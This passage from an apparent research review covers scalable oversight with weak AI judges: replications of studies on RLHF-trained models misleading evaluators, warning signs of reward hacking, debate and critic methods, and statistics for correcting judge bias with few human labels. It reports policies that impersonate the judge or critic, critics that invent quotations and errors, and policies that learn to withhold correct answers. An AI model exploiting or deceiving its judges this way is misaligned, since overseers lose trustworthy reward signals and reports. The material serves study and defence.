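A later replication casts serious doubt on the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story text, so they had no way to check whether an answer was correct. Under these conditions, the policy had little to learn except persuasion.

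Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the stories, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason step by step. Training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. They also brought back the missing information problem while keeping the newer model. Accuracy then stayed near chance, but it did not fall as the score rose. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings. In the programming task, the code had also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, which may have affected those results.

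The original study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary human feedback, in which raters can usually see the material they need. It is more relevant to a judge that lacks the knowledge to check an answer, because such a judge is much like a reward model that was not given the story. The replication offers some hope, since it suggests that a policy will often learn to answer correctly if it is able to and the judge can tell which answers are correct.

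### Does it matter how far ahead the policy is?

A judge may fail because it is weak in absolute terms or because it is much weaker than the policy. If the gap matters most, the same judge becomes riskier to use each time the policy improves. The few experiments that varied the policy and kept the judge fixed found surprisingly little effect. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the true scores of 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter policies peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting policy, although the larger one had less to gain. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical training with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies and the same weak judge. The share of new credits that the panel rejected started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, as it had with the 7-billion-parameter policy.

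Wang measured each judge's quality by how often it scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. Better judges tended to lose less of their ability to reject wrong answers during training. This loss had a correlation of −0.69 with judge quality and −0.30 with the gap between judge and policy. One judge with 0.6 billion parameters, paired with a policy of 1.5 billion, lost 98% of its initial ability to reject wrong answers. A judge of similar quality and the same size as the policy lost 97%. With only 12 combinations, Wang could not statistically determine whether judge quality or the gap explained the loss.

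But in the same data, the judges were less accurate on the stronger policy's answers, as they were in Singh and colleagues' tests. The weakest of the four judges that scored both policies had a 74% chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one for the weaker policy, and a 68% chance for the stronger one. None of these experiments tested a judge that was much weaker than a highly capable policy, which is the case a frontier laboratory would most want to know about.

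### Signs to watch for

The developer should save copies of the policy often, so that training can go back to an earlier one. In Wang's experiments, most judges had lost 30% of their ability to reject wrong answers within 25 steps. Larger models may take longer, but checking only at the end is too late. During training, these signs deserve attention:

- The training judge's score keeps rising while another judge's score stalls or falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compared the training judge with a stronger one from a different model family every 20 steps. On a set of research questions, the second judge's score fell 22 points from its peak while the first kept rising. A constant difference between the judges is less worrying than a growing one. A second judge is no guarantee, however, since Liu and colleagues' policy fooled two.
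- The judge accepts more answers, but accuracy on questions with known answers doesn't improve. A few hundred such questions are enough to show a large discrepancy, and no second judge is needed.
- Scores jump suddenly or approach the maximum. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. The developer should read a sample of answers from both sides of the jump.
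- Answers become longer, more flattering or full of praise for themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these as typical results of training against judges that use rubrics.
- Answers become suspiciously alike. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original story experiment, the trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.
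- The policy refuses more questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that policies learned to withhold correct answers they knew because the judge had doubted answers of that kind. A jury of several judges did not fix this when its members shared the doubt.
- The policy stops absorbing the criteria it is meant to learn. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then calculated how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without them. This difference normally shrinks as the policy learns. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the point at which the frontier panel's score peaked. The weak judge's own score was still rising at the end.

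## Giving a weak judge help

A developer who sees these signs may have no better judge available, but can often get better verdicts from the current one. The easiest aids to provide make the judge do more work. The harder ones add something it lacks, such as a person's answer, a second opinion or the policy's own knowledge.

### More work from the same judge

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of queries and cancels position bias, but it doesn't correct other errors. For example, a judge that misses the invented lease in the flatmate summary will miss it in both orders.

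Step-by-step reasoning makes every verdict longer. It helps a judge use what it knows, but Krumdick and colleagues found with GPT-4o that it can make verdicts worse on questions the judge itself answers incorrectly. Reasoning also seems to make a judge harder to exploit. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a small judge, then turned off the judge's reasoning, limited its replies to 50 words and trained again. The policy learned to fool the restricted judge sooner. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges also resisted exploitation for longer than their other judges, until a policy learned to deceive them.

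### Rubrics and reference answers

A rubric lists what a good answer must do, and the judge marks each point. A person can write one rubric for a whole type of task, or the judge can write its own before comparing the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges tended to change their standards from one pair of answers to the next, even when the question stayed the same, and that writing the rubric first made them substantially more consistent. But a judge can apply a bad rubric consistently, and it won't count anything the rubric leaves out. Weak judges also misapply good rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues' judge often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, so such criteria are worth splitting in two.

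Reference answers take more work because a person has to write one for each question. At ten minutes each, 10,000 answers would take about 1,700 hours. Reference answers also produced the largest gain of any aid in this section. In Krumdick and colleagues' test, they let GPT-4o judge questions it had got wrong almost as well as those it had got right. The remaining errors occur when the judge overrules the reference or the reference is wrong. References will be wrong more often as the models being trained overtake the people who write the references. If the answers are short, a program can compare them with the reference, and the developer may not need a judge.

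### Panels

Taking a majority vote among several judges reduces random error but makes a common systematic error worse, and it multiplies the cost by the number of judges. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, and a majority of seven is right 87% of the time. On a kind of question where each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time. Real judges share many mistakes, so voting improves their accuracy less than it does in the 70% example.

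Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested panels of judges on 100 disputed claims about little-known science and technology. The researchers first told about half the judges something true about the general topic and the other half something false, so accuracy started near 50% by design. The judges then read a debate about the claim and voted. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the majority vote was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it, a gain that could be due to chance. Seven copies did not do significantly better than three. When three copies had to discuss the claim and reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

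Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from five different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up correct answers about twice as often as wrong ones (16.5% against 8.6%), whereas in the mixed panels they gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones (27.8% against 11.1%). A false belief planted in a prompt is an artificial kind of mistake, but the experiment supports choosing different models over adding more copies, and counting votes without forcing agreement.

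### Debate and its mixed record

A panel adds judges, but they may not know any more than the first one. The policy does know more, and debate is a way to make its knowledge available to the judge. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two equally capable models argue for opposing answers while a weaker judge, human or AI, decides who is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge hears only that side.

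*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not. A program marked quotations that appeared in the story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those. Model judges chose the right one of two answers 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 54% after consultancy and 48% with no help. For human judges the figures were 88%, 78% and 60%. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they did the same for consultants.

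The judge in this experiment was weaker only because it lacked the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, and used judges less capable than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. This is a weak baseline, because a consultant assigned the wrong answer spends the whole session misleading the judge. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the study, debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question alone, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked.

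### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version closer to what a developer would need. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. The same model, acting as the critic, then states whether it agrees with the answer. Both argue their case over two rounds, and a weaker model marks the answer correct or incorrect. Neither debater has to defend an assigned position. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer argues for its own answer without a critic.

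The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ask the solver to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. The researchers scored each judge by macro-F1. For answers that are really correct,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts correct answers that the judge approved, $FP$ wrong answers that it approved and $FN$ correct answers that it rejected. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent figure for wrong answers. It penalises judges that approve everything. If 70 answers in 100 are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

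The percentages in the table are the share of problems each model solved alone. In every pair, the judge solved fewer problems than the other model, so it counts as a weak judge here.

| Problems | Debater | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
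| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The gains of 1.4 and −0.2 points are statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the test could have missed a true gain of three to five points. The 14.0-point gain for the first pair is partly due to the judge's instructions to distrust the proposer and verify everything. In some debates the judge invented a counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake, and rejected an answer that both debaters had accepted. With simpler instructions, the judge's consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. Telling a weak judge to be more sceptical can therefore make its judgments worse.

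Debate helped in the pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. It failed with gpt-oss, where the critic was slightly worse at this than the judge, and with the smaller Qwen pair, where the critic was only 0.7 points better. Every debater, including those two, was better at checking answers than at producing them, so the usual argument that checking is easier than solving doesn't predict when debate will work. The critic has to detect errors that the judge would miss on its own.

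The judge also had to check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairs, the judge had done so in at least 91% of these cases after a debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases after hearing only the proposer, but in 31% after a debate, when it tended to summarise the disagreement instead.

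Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the study can't show whether a judge that checks carefully would benefit from a mediocre critic, or a careless judge from an excellent one. But a developer can test both conditions before training, using a few hundred answers with known verdicts and a sample of transcripts.

### Why one critique was nearly enough

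Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge scored 0.66 when it saw only the answer, 0.69 after consultancy, 0.85 after a single critique and 0.83 after the full debate. In the successful pairs, the verdict after one critique matched the verdict after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A good first critique already contains the decisive evidence, such as an input on which the program fails, so more argument rarely changes the verdict once the judge has checked that evidence. Unlike the critic, a second consultant that wrote and defended a separate answer made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pair, and it lowered the score by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

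With one critique, the 35-billion-parameter judge scored 0.85, as well as a 122-billion-parameter judge that read the same critique. Without a critique, the larger judge scored 0.80.

In the successful pairs, debate reduced the judge's rate of approving wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and left its rate of rejecting correct ones about the same. False approvals are usually the more harmful error in training. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a question and all are wrong. An accurate judge gives each a zero, and the policy learns nothing. If the judge approves one, training reinforces only that wrong answer. If all eight are correct and the judge rejects one, training still reinforces seven correct answers. False rejections do more damage on hard questions, where the rejected answer may be the only correct one, and consistent false rejections can train a policy to withhold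 correct answers it could give.

The remaining errors are those the critic shares with the proposer. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers, as one would expect when the same model plays both roles. A critic from another model family might catch more of these errors, if the developer has one that is good enough.

### Fitting the results together

These two conditions help explain the earlier results. Khan and colleagues' debaters always had an advantage because they could read the story, and the judge could trust the marked quotations. When the judge can see the whole problem, the debaters may have little or no advantage.

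Carro and colleagues' results with single judges are less encouraging. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned claims, one true and one false. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy did not help. Of eight model judges with no planted beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 85% to 90%. Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. The comparison somewhat overstates how much more debate helps people than models, because the researchers had balanced the human group so that about half started with a false belief, which left them more to correct. But Gemma's drop shows that hearing both sides can make a very weak judge less accurate.

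Oversight also becomes less reliable as the capability gap grows. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, fitted curves for how often a weaker model successfully oversees a stronger one in four games. General capability was measured in Elo ratings, which come from chess, where a player rated 400 points lower can expect to score about 9% of the available points. At a gap of 400, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other games, which included finding hidden flaws in code. These estimates assume a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. The rates fell further for stronger systems. Elasky and colleagues found that debate produced large gains even where the judge was a far worse solver than the debater, but they measured improvement, and a judge can gain 14 points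 and still be unreliable.

Debate may also be the wrong format for helping a weak judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took two models that had given different answers to expert-level questions and told them to find the exact point on which they disagreed. Either model could adopt the other's answer. The judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. When the two models agreed, the judge had little left to decide, so this method relies heavily on their honesty and doesn't help when both agree on the same wrong answer.

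### Debate during training

A policy may still learn to exploit a judge that gives better verdicts on existing answers. The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues is the best test of this so far. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the competition-style maths problems. The policy started with slightly lower accuracy than the judge and soon overtook it. In the debate version, the policy played both proposer and critic. The judge voted eight times on each answer. The proposer earned the share $r$ of votes that accepted the answer, and the critic earned $1-r$.

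Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the policy learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained commentary that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference ((74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6)). This fraction is measured from the peak accuracy of the policy trained without a critic, whereas Burns and colleagues' PGR is measured from the weak supervisor's own accuracy. The two-point gain is modest, but the stability matters more because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

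The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, so the researchers had to limit them to 50 to 150 words. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it was rewarded only for rejections. With the handicapped judge, the critic invented quotations and errors. Letting the proposer reply helped considerably in that setting, although replies had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests. An opponent probably matters more when the critic has been rewarded for winning. A fixed critic, which never trained alongside the policy, did no better than no critic.

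### The weak model as critic

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The weak model only has to make a comment that helps improve the answer, such as noting that it ignores a condition in the question. It doesn't have to know the right answer or choose between two answers.

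The first experiments gave larger models comments from smaller ones, without any training. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, went from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with comments from a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. Qwen3-8B solved two more of 60 competition maths problems with comments from a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

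Much of the IFEval gain may have come simply from giving the model a second attempt. The researchers took comments that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where they could find any, and reused them on other answers. With these bad comments, the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on 88.0% of questions, compared with 77.8% with no revision. The researchers did not test the strong model revising its answer without a comment, so the value of the weak model's advice remains unclear.

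For training, Jin and colleagues kept a comment only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. They then trained the strong model to behave without the comment as it would have behaved with it. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a comment $f$, training minimises

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x, f, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to its $t$-th fragment, and the second distribution is held fixed as the target. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% and then fell back to 39.3%.

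The weakness of this proposal is its filter, which keeps only comments that led to a correct answer. The developer therefore needs to know which answers are correct, but relying on a weak judge is difficult because often nobody knows. Without the filter, misleading comments would enter the training data. The method gives the weak model an easier task, but someone still has to decide whether the revision was an improvement.

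### Matters of taste and value

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with right answers. Some of the benefit may carry over to messy tasks, because they contain checkable parts. A critic can point out that the flatmate post never mentions a lease, that an experiment lacks a control group or that a character who died in chapter two speaks in chapter five. The judge can check each claim even if it couldn't have found the problem itself. Elasky and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis they haven't tested.

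The case against this help is that many disagreements remain after everyone has noticed the same things. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, all seven people agreed that one answer was more carefully qualified and the other more direct, but they split two to five over which was better. A critic that pointed out the qualifications would have told them nothing new. The judge also has no factual test for a persuasive critic's claim that a condolence letter is too formal, whereas it can expose a false claim about a program by running the program. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour, so a debate about values may tilt towards the policy's existing preferences.

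Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested AI judges on about 900 questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. When asked directly, the models often called these questions debatable. When they compared two opposing answers, they declared a tie far less often, and they were usually less neutral after a debate than when asked directly. Changing the debaters hardly changed how often a given judge declared a tie. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance whoever is debating, but the share of ties can't show this, because a judge could switch sides on many questions without declaring more ties. The models are also old, and a tie isn't always the right verdict on a question that divides people. Still, the study provides no evidence that debate makes a judge better at recognising a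 real split.

The most promising experiment on taste gives the judge human reasons instead of more argument between models. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, used preference data in which people had written a sentence or two explaining each choice. They trained a judge that doesn't see the explanation to reason as it would if it did, which is the same idea as Jin and colleagues' training method. These judges scored 2 to 9 points higher on general chat, factuality and staying on topic than judges trained only on whether their verdicts were right. With 30 billion parameters, for instance, accuracy on chat rose from 74.1% to 80.5%. Training only on verdicts worked as well or better for mathematics.

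Hong and colleagues then had each judge pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the chosen piece to a reference 63.2% of the time when the judge had learned from human reasons, and 55.6% when it had learned only from verdicts. No people rated the writing, and the researchers didn't train a policy against either judge. But the result fits Cao and colleagues' finding that judges often identify the same qualities but weigh them differently, since a written reason shows which quality decided the verdict.

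A developer who wants to use a critic on such tasks can run the earlier test for split opinions with and without the critique. If the critique moves the judge's probabilities closer to the share of people who chose each answer, it is helping. If it makes the judge more confident on pairs where the raters split evenly, it is only persuading the judge, and training will reward the policy for whatever the critic favors.

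## Checking the trained model with a limited number of human labels

The judge's score is almost always higher after training, but the trained model may have raised it by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The same judge would repeat those mistakes on new prompts, and a second judge may share them. The developer therefore needs human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect, and will want to know how many of them the judge can replace.

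Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can reduce the number of human labels needed to evaluate that model by at most half.

### A judge that ranks models backwards

In their setup, every answer gets two scores, one from a person and one from the judge. Each score is 1 if the rater accepts the answer and 0 if not. In a comparison, a 1 means the rater preferred this model's answer to a rival's. A model's true score is its average human score over all the prompts it might face, and its judge score is the average of the judge's scores over the same prompts. Judge bias is the judge score minus the true score. Agreement is the share of answers on which the person and the judge give the same score.

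Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and the judge is right on 80 of them. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on those 80 and 15 more, so B is the better model by 95 correct answers to 85. But the judge gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, a model matches it only by being wrong too, which A does 15 times and B does 5 times. A perfect model would score 80. A policy trained on these scores would lose reward for every question that it got right and the judge got wrong.

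Dorner and colleagues proved that the ranking always reverses like this if the questions have two possible answers and every model is right wherever the judge is right. Real models fit that description only roughly, but closely enough to distort the ranking. When the researchers graded the ten best models on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, against Llama 3 70B's answers instead of the answer key, the ranking was badly scrambled, even though Llama was right 79% of the time. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but chose its wrong answers at random, left the ranking almost intact, so the damage came from systematic errors, as it does in training.

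### Agreement can hide a large bias

Most judges read the answer instead of just comparing it with their own, so a more general description needs three numbers. Let $b$ be the model's true score, $p$ the share of good answers that the judge accepts and $q$ the share of bad answers that it rejects. Then

$$\text{bias} = (1-b)(1-q) - b(1-p), \qquad \text{agreement} = bp + (1-b)q.$$

Suppose a model's answers are good 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 85% of good answers and rejects 60% of bad ones. Wrongly accepting 40% of the bad answers adds 4 points to the model's score, and wrongly rejecting 15% of the good ones removes 13.5. The judge therefore gives the model 80.5% instead of 90%, a bias of −9.5 points. Agreement is still 82.5% (76.5% + 6%), which many developers would be happy with.

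The bias also depends on the model. If the same judge had scored this model before training, when only half its answers were good, it would have reported 62.5%, 12.5 points too high. The judge would then show an 18-point improvement when the real improvement was 40 points.

Agreement limits the bias only loosely. With 82.5% agreement, the bias can be up to 17.5 points in either direction, so the judge can rank two models in the wrong order even if their true scores are almost 35 points apart. A developer would need agreement above 99.5% on both models to be sure of ranking them correctly when they are one point apart. A judge with no bias can still be useless. If it accepted 90% of this model's answers at random, it would report the right score without telling good answers from bad ones.

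### Prediction-powered inference

A small sample of human scores can correct for the judge's bias. The usual method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It combines judge scores on a large set of answers with human scores on a small random sample that the judge has also scored.

Suppose the judge accepts 80.5% of 10,000 answers. People label another 500 and accept 452 of them, or 90.4%, while the judge accepts 407 of the same 500, or 81.4%. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about 9 points too low, and adding 9 points to its rate on the large set gives an estimate that people would accept 89.5% of those answers.

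This full correction isn't always a good idea, because the measured gap of 9 points has its own sampling error. A tuned version of the method uses only part of it:

$$\hat\theta = \bar H_n + \lambda\,(\bar J_N - \bar J_n)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the estimate of the true score, $\bar H_n$ is the average human score on the $n$ labelled answers, and $\bar J_n$ and $\bar J_N$ are the judge's average scores on the labelled answers and on the $N$ others. The bracket shows whether the labelled sample happened to be easier or harder than the rest, according to the judge's scores, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that difference. Setting $\lambda = 1$ applies the full correction, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves the judge's scores out of the estimate.

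If $N$ is so large that $\bar J_N$ has almost no sampling error, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\mathrm{Var}(H) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(H,J) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(J)\Big].$$

The best choice is $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(H,J)/\mathrm{Var}(J)$. Substituting it gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)}{n}\,(1-r^2),$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the human and judge scores (not the reward, which had the same letter earlier). Human labels alone would give $\mathrm{Var}(H)/n$. The judge therefore makes each human label worth

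$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

labels. In the example, $\mathrm{Var}(H)$ is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, $\mathrm{Var}(J)$ is 0.805 × 0.195 = 0.157 and the covariance is 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.805) = 0.0405. That makes $r^2$ about 0.116 and the gain about 1.13, so 500 human labels do the work of about 566. The best $\lambda$ is 0.26, the estimate is 90.2%, and the margin of error falls from 2.6 points to 2.5. After all this statistics the judge has saved the developer 66 labels.

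An older correction, from epidemiology, estimates $p$ and $q$ from the human labels and works backwards from the judge score to the true score:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\bar J_N + q - 1}{p + q - 1}$$

This is how a doctor might estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples PPI has a smaller variance than this method, and that no method does better than tuned PPI on yes-or-no scores in the same setting. Their variance formulas give very different results for the example:

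| How the developer uses 500 human labels | Number of plain human labels this is worth |
|---|---|
| Ignore the judge | 500 |
| Tuned PPI | 566 |
| PPI with the full correction | 271 |
| Correct by the judge's measured error rates | 66 |

With a judge this poor, two of the three corrections are worse than ignoring it.

### Why the gain cannot exceed two

Dorner and colleagues showed that $r^2$ is at most 0.5 if agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score. The gain is then at most a factor of two, however many answers the judge scores.

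Suppose, for example, that a model is right 95% of the time and the judge is wrong on 5% of the model's answers. With that error rate, the judge is most useful if it catches every bad answer and makes mistakes only by rejecting good ones. Even then, half of the answers it rejects are good, and the gain is 1.9. A better model gives fewer bad answers, so the judge's mistakes can easily outnumber them.

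The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The human scores are yes-or-no, and the labelled answers are a random sample.
- The method is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many samples, and it uses only the scores, not the content of the prompts.
- Nobody knows the judge's error rates in advance.
- Judging and answering are about equally hard, so that comparing the judge's agreement with the model's true score is a fair comparison of ability.

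Some answers are easy to check, so the last assumption often fails, which helps the developer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. In head-to-head comparisons the condition may not hold, since a trained policy might win only 60% of comparisons with its starting model while the judge agrees with people on 80%. Even so, if the judge is right 80% of the time whichever answer people prefer, the gain is only about 1.5. When wins and losses are evenly balanced, a judge with equal error rates on both needs more than 85% agreement with people for a gain above two, and noise in the human labels makes that level hard for any judge to reach.

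The gain can also be well below the limit. If the judge is strictly worse than the model on yes-or-no questions, as in the example with models A and B, the gain is at most 1.125. For A and B it is about 1.01, so 500 human labels used with the judge are as informative as about 505 without it.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain on real benchmarks. On MMLU, where the judge's own answers replaced the answer key, the gain was below two, and often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4's verdicts replaced the experts', the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the gain was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

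All of these models are old, and the MMLU judges never read any reasoning, so that test doesn't measure how much a judge can gain from checking a worked answer. The same mathematics applies to newer models, though, and a developer can calculate $r^2$ from a few hundred labels to see how much a judge would help. The judge in the example would fail the rule of thumb suggested in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), which is that a judge is worth using when $r^2$ is at least 0.4, where it helps as much as having about 50% more human labels, and isn't when $r^2$ is below 0.2.

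Arawjo also tested what happens when researchers skip the correction because their judge agrees well with people. For several standard agreement measures on rating scales, simulated studies most often found differences that didn't exist when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. His software requires at least 15 human labels to correct a judge. That is enough for the method to behave properly but far too few for a useful answer, since 15 labels on a model with a true score of 90% leave a margin of error of about 15 points.

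### Error rates from before training

Human labels used to measure the judge before training probably can't be reused to correct for its errors afterwards. The correction by error rates uses $p$ and $q$, which depend on the answers being judged as well as on the judge. Training pushes the policy towards bad answers that the judge accepts, so $q$ is likely to fall.

Suppose the judge rejected 60% of bad answers before training and rejects only 20% afterwards, while still accepting 85% of good ones. If 70% of the trained policy's answers are good, the judge accepts 83.5% of them overall. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives (0.835 − 0.40)/(0.85 − 0.40), or about 97%, which is further from the true 70% than the uncorrected figure.

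*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this kind of failure when comparing two real models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at spotting Gemma 3's mistakes than Qwen's, and the shared correction magnified the difference.

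Tuned PPI with separate labels for each model at least ranked the two models correctly, but its estimates of Gemma's lead, 13 to 15 points, were too high, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. All four estimates compare the same two models on the same subject, so the errors may come from one unlucky sample. On maths questions, where the two models were almost tied, the same method correctly showed almost no difference.

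Fiedler recommends checking whether the judge's error rates differ between the models before applying the same correction to them. On the maths questions, this check found no clear difference, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. Human labels on the trained model's answers are safer, and the developer needs a new set of labels after each substantial round of training.

### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

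If a developer knew the judge's exact error rates, the 500 human labels and 10,000 judge scores in the earlier example would give an estimate as precise as one from about 1,660 human labels. That is about 3.3 times the number actually collected, well above the limit of two. No developer knows the exact rates for a newly trained policy, but it may be possible to estimate a rough range.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that estimates the true score and the judge's error rates together, by choosing the combination that best explains all the human and judge scores. The error rates must fall within set bounds. These bounds could come from outside knowledge, but in the experiments they come from the same human labels, as ranges with a 75% probability of containing each rate.

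The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with tuned PPI and similar methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence, and bounding the judge's errors in each group, lowered the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The biggest improvements came when human labels were scarce. A 9% reduction is about equivalent to having 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to having 43% more.

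The bounds introduce some bias. If they exclude the judge's real error rate, the estimate stays wrong no matter how many answers the judge scores. When bad answers are rare, a wrong bound on how often the judge rejects good ones does the most damage. Bounds from before training would be a poor choice for the same reason that old error rates are. Shen and colleagues also used judges that were much larger than the models they judged, such as Llama 3.3 70B for Alpaca 7B, so the experiments don't show how the method works with a weak judge. The method looks most useful to a developer who has a hundred labels and can't get more.

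### Sending only some cases to people

The limit of two assumes that people label a random sample. A developer may do better by sending people the answers on which the judge is likely to be wrong, as long as the calculation allows for that choice. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, give each answer $t$ a probability $\pi_t$ of going to a person and estimate the true score as

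$$\hat\theta = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[J_t + (H_t - J_t)\,\frac{\xi_t}{\pi_t}\Big],$$

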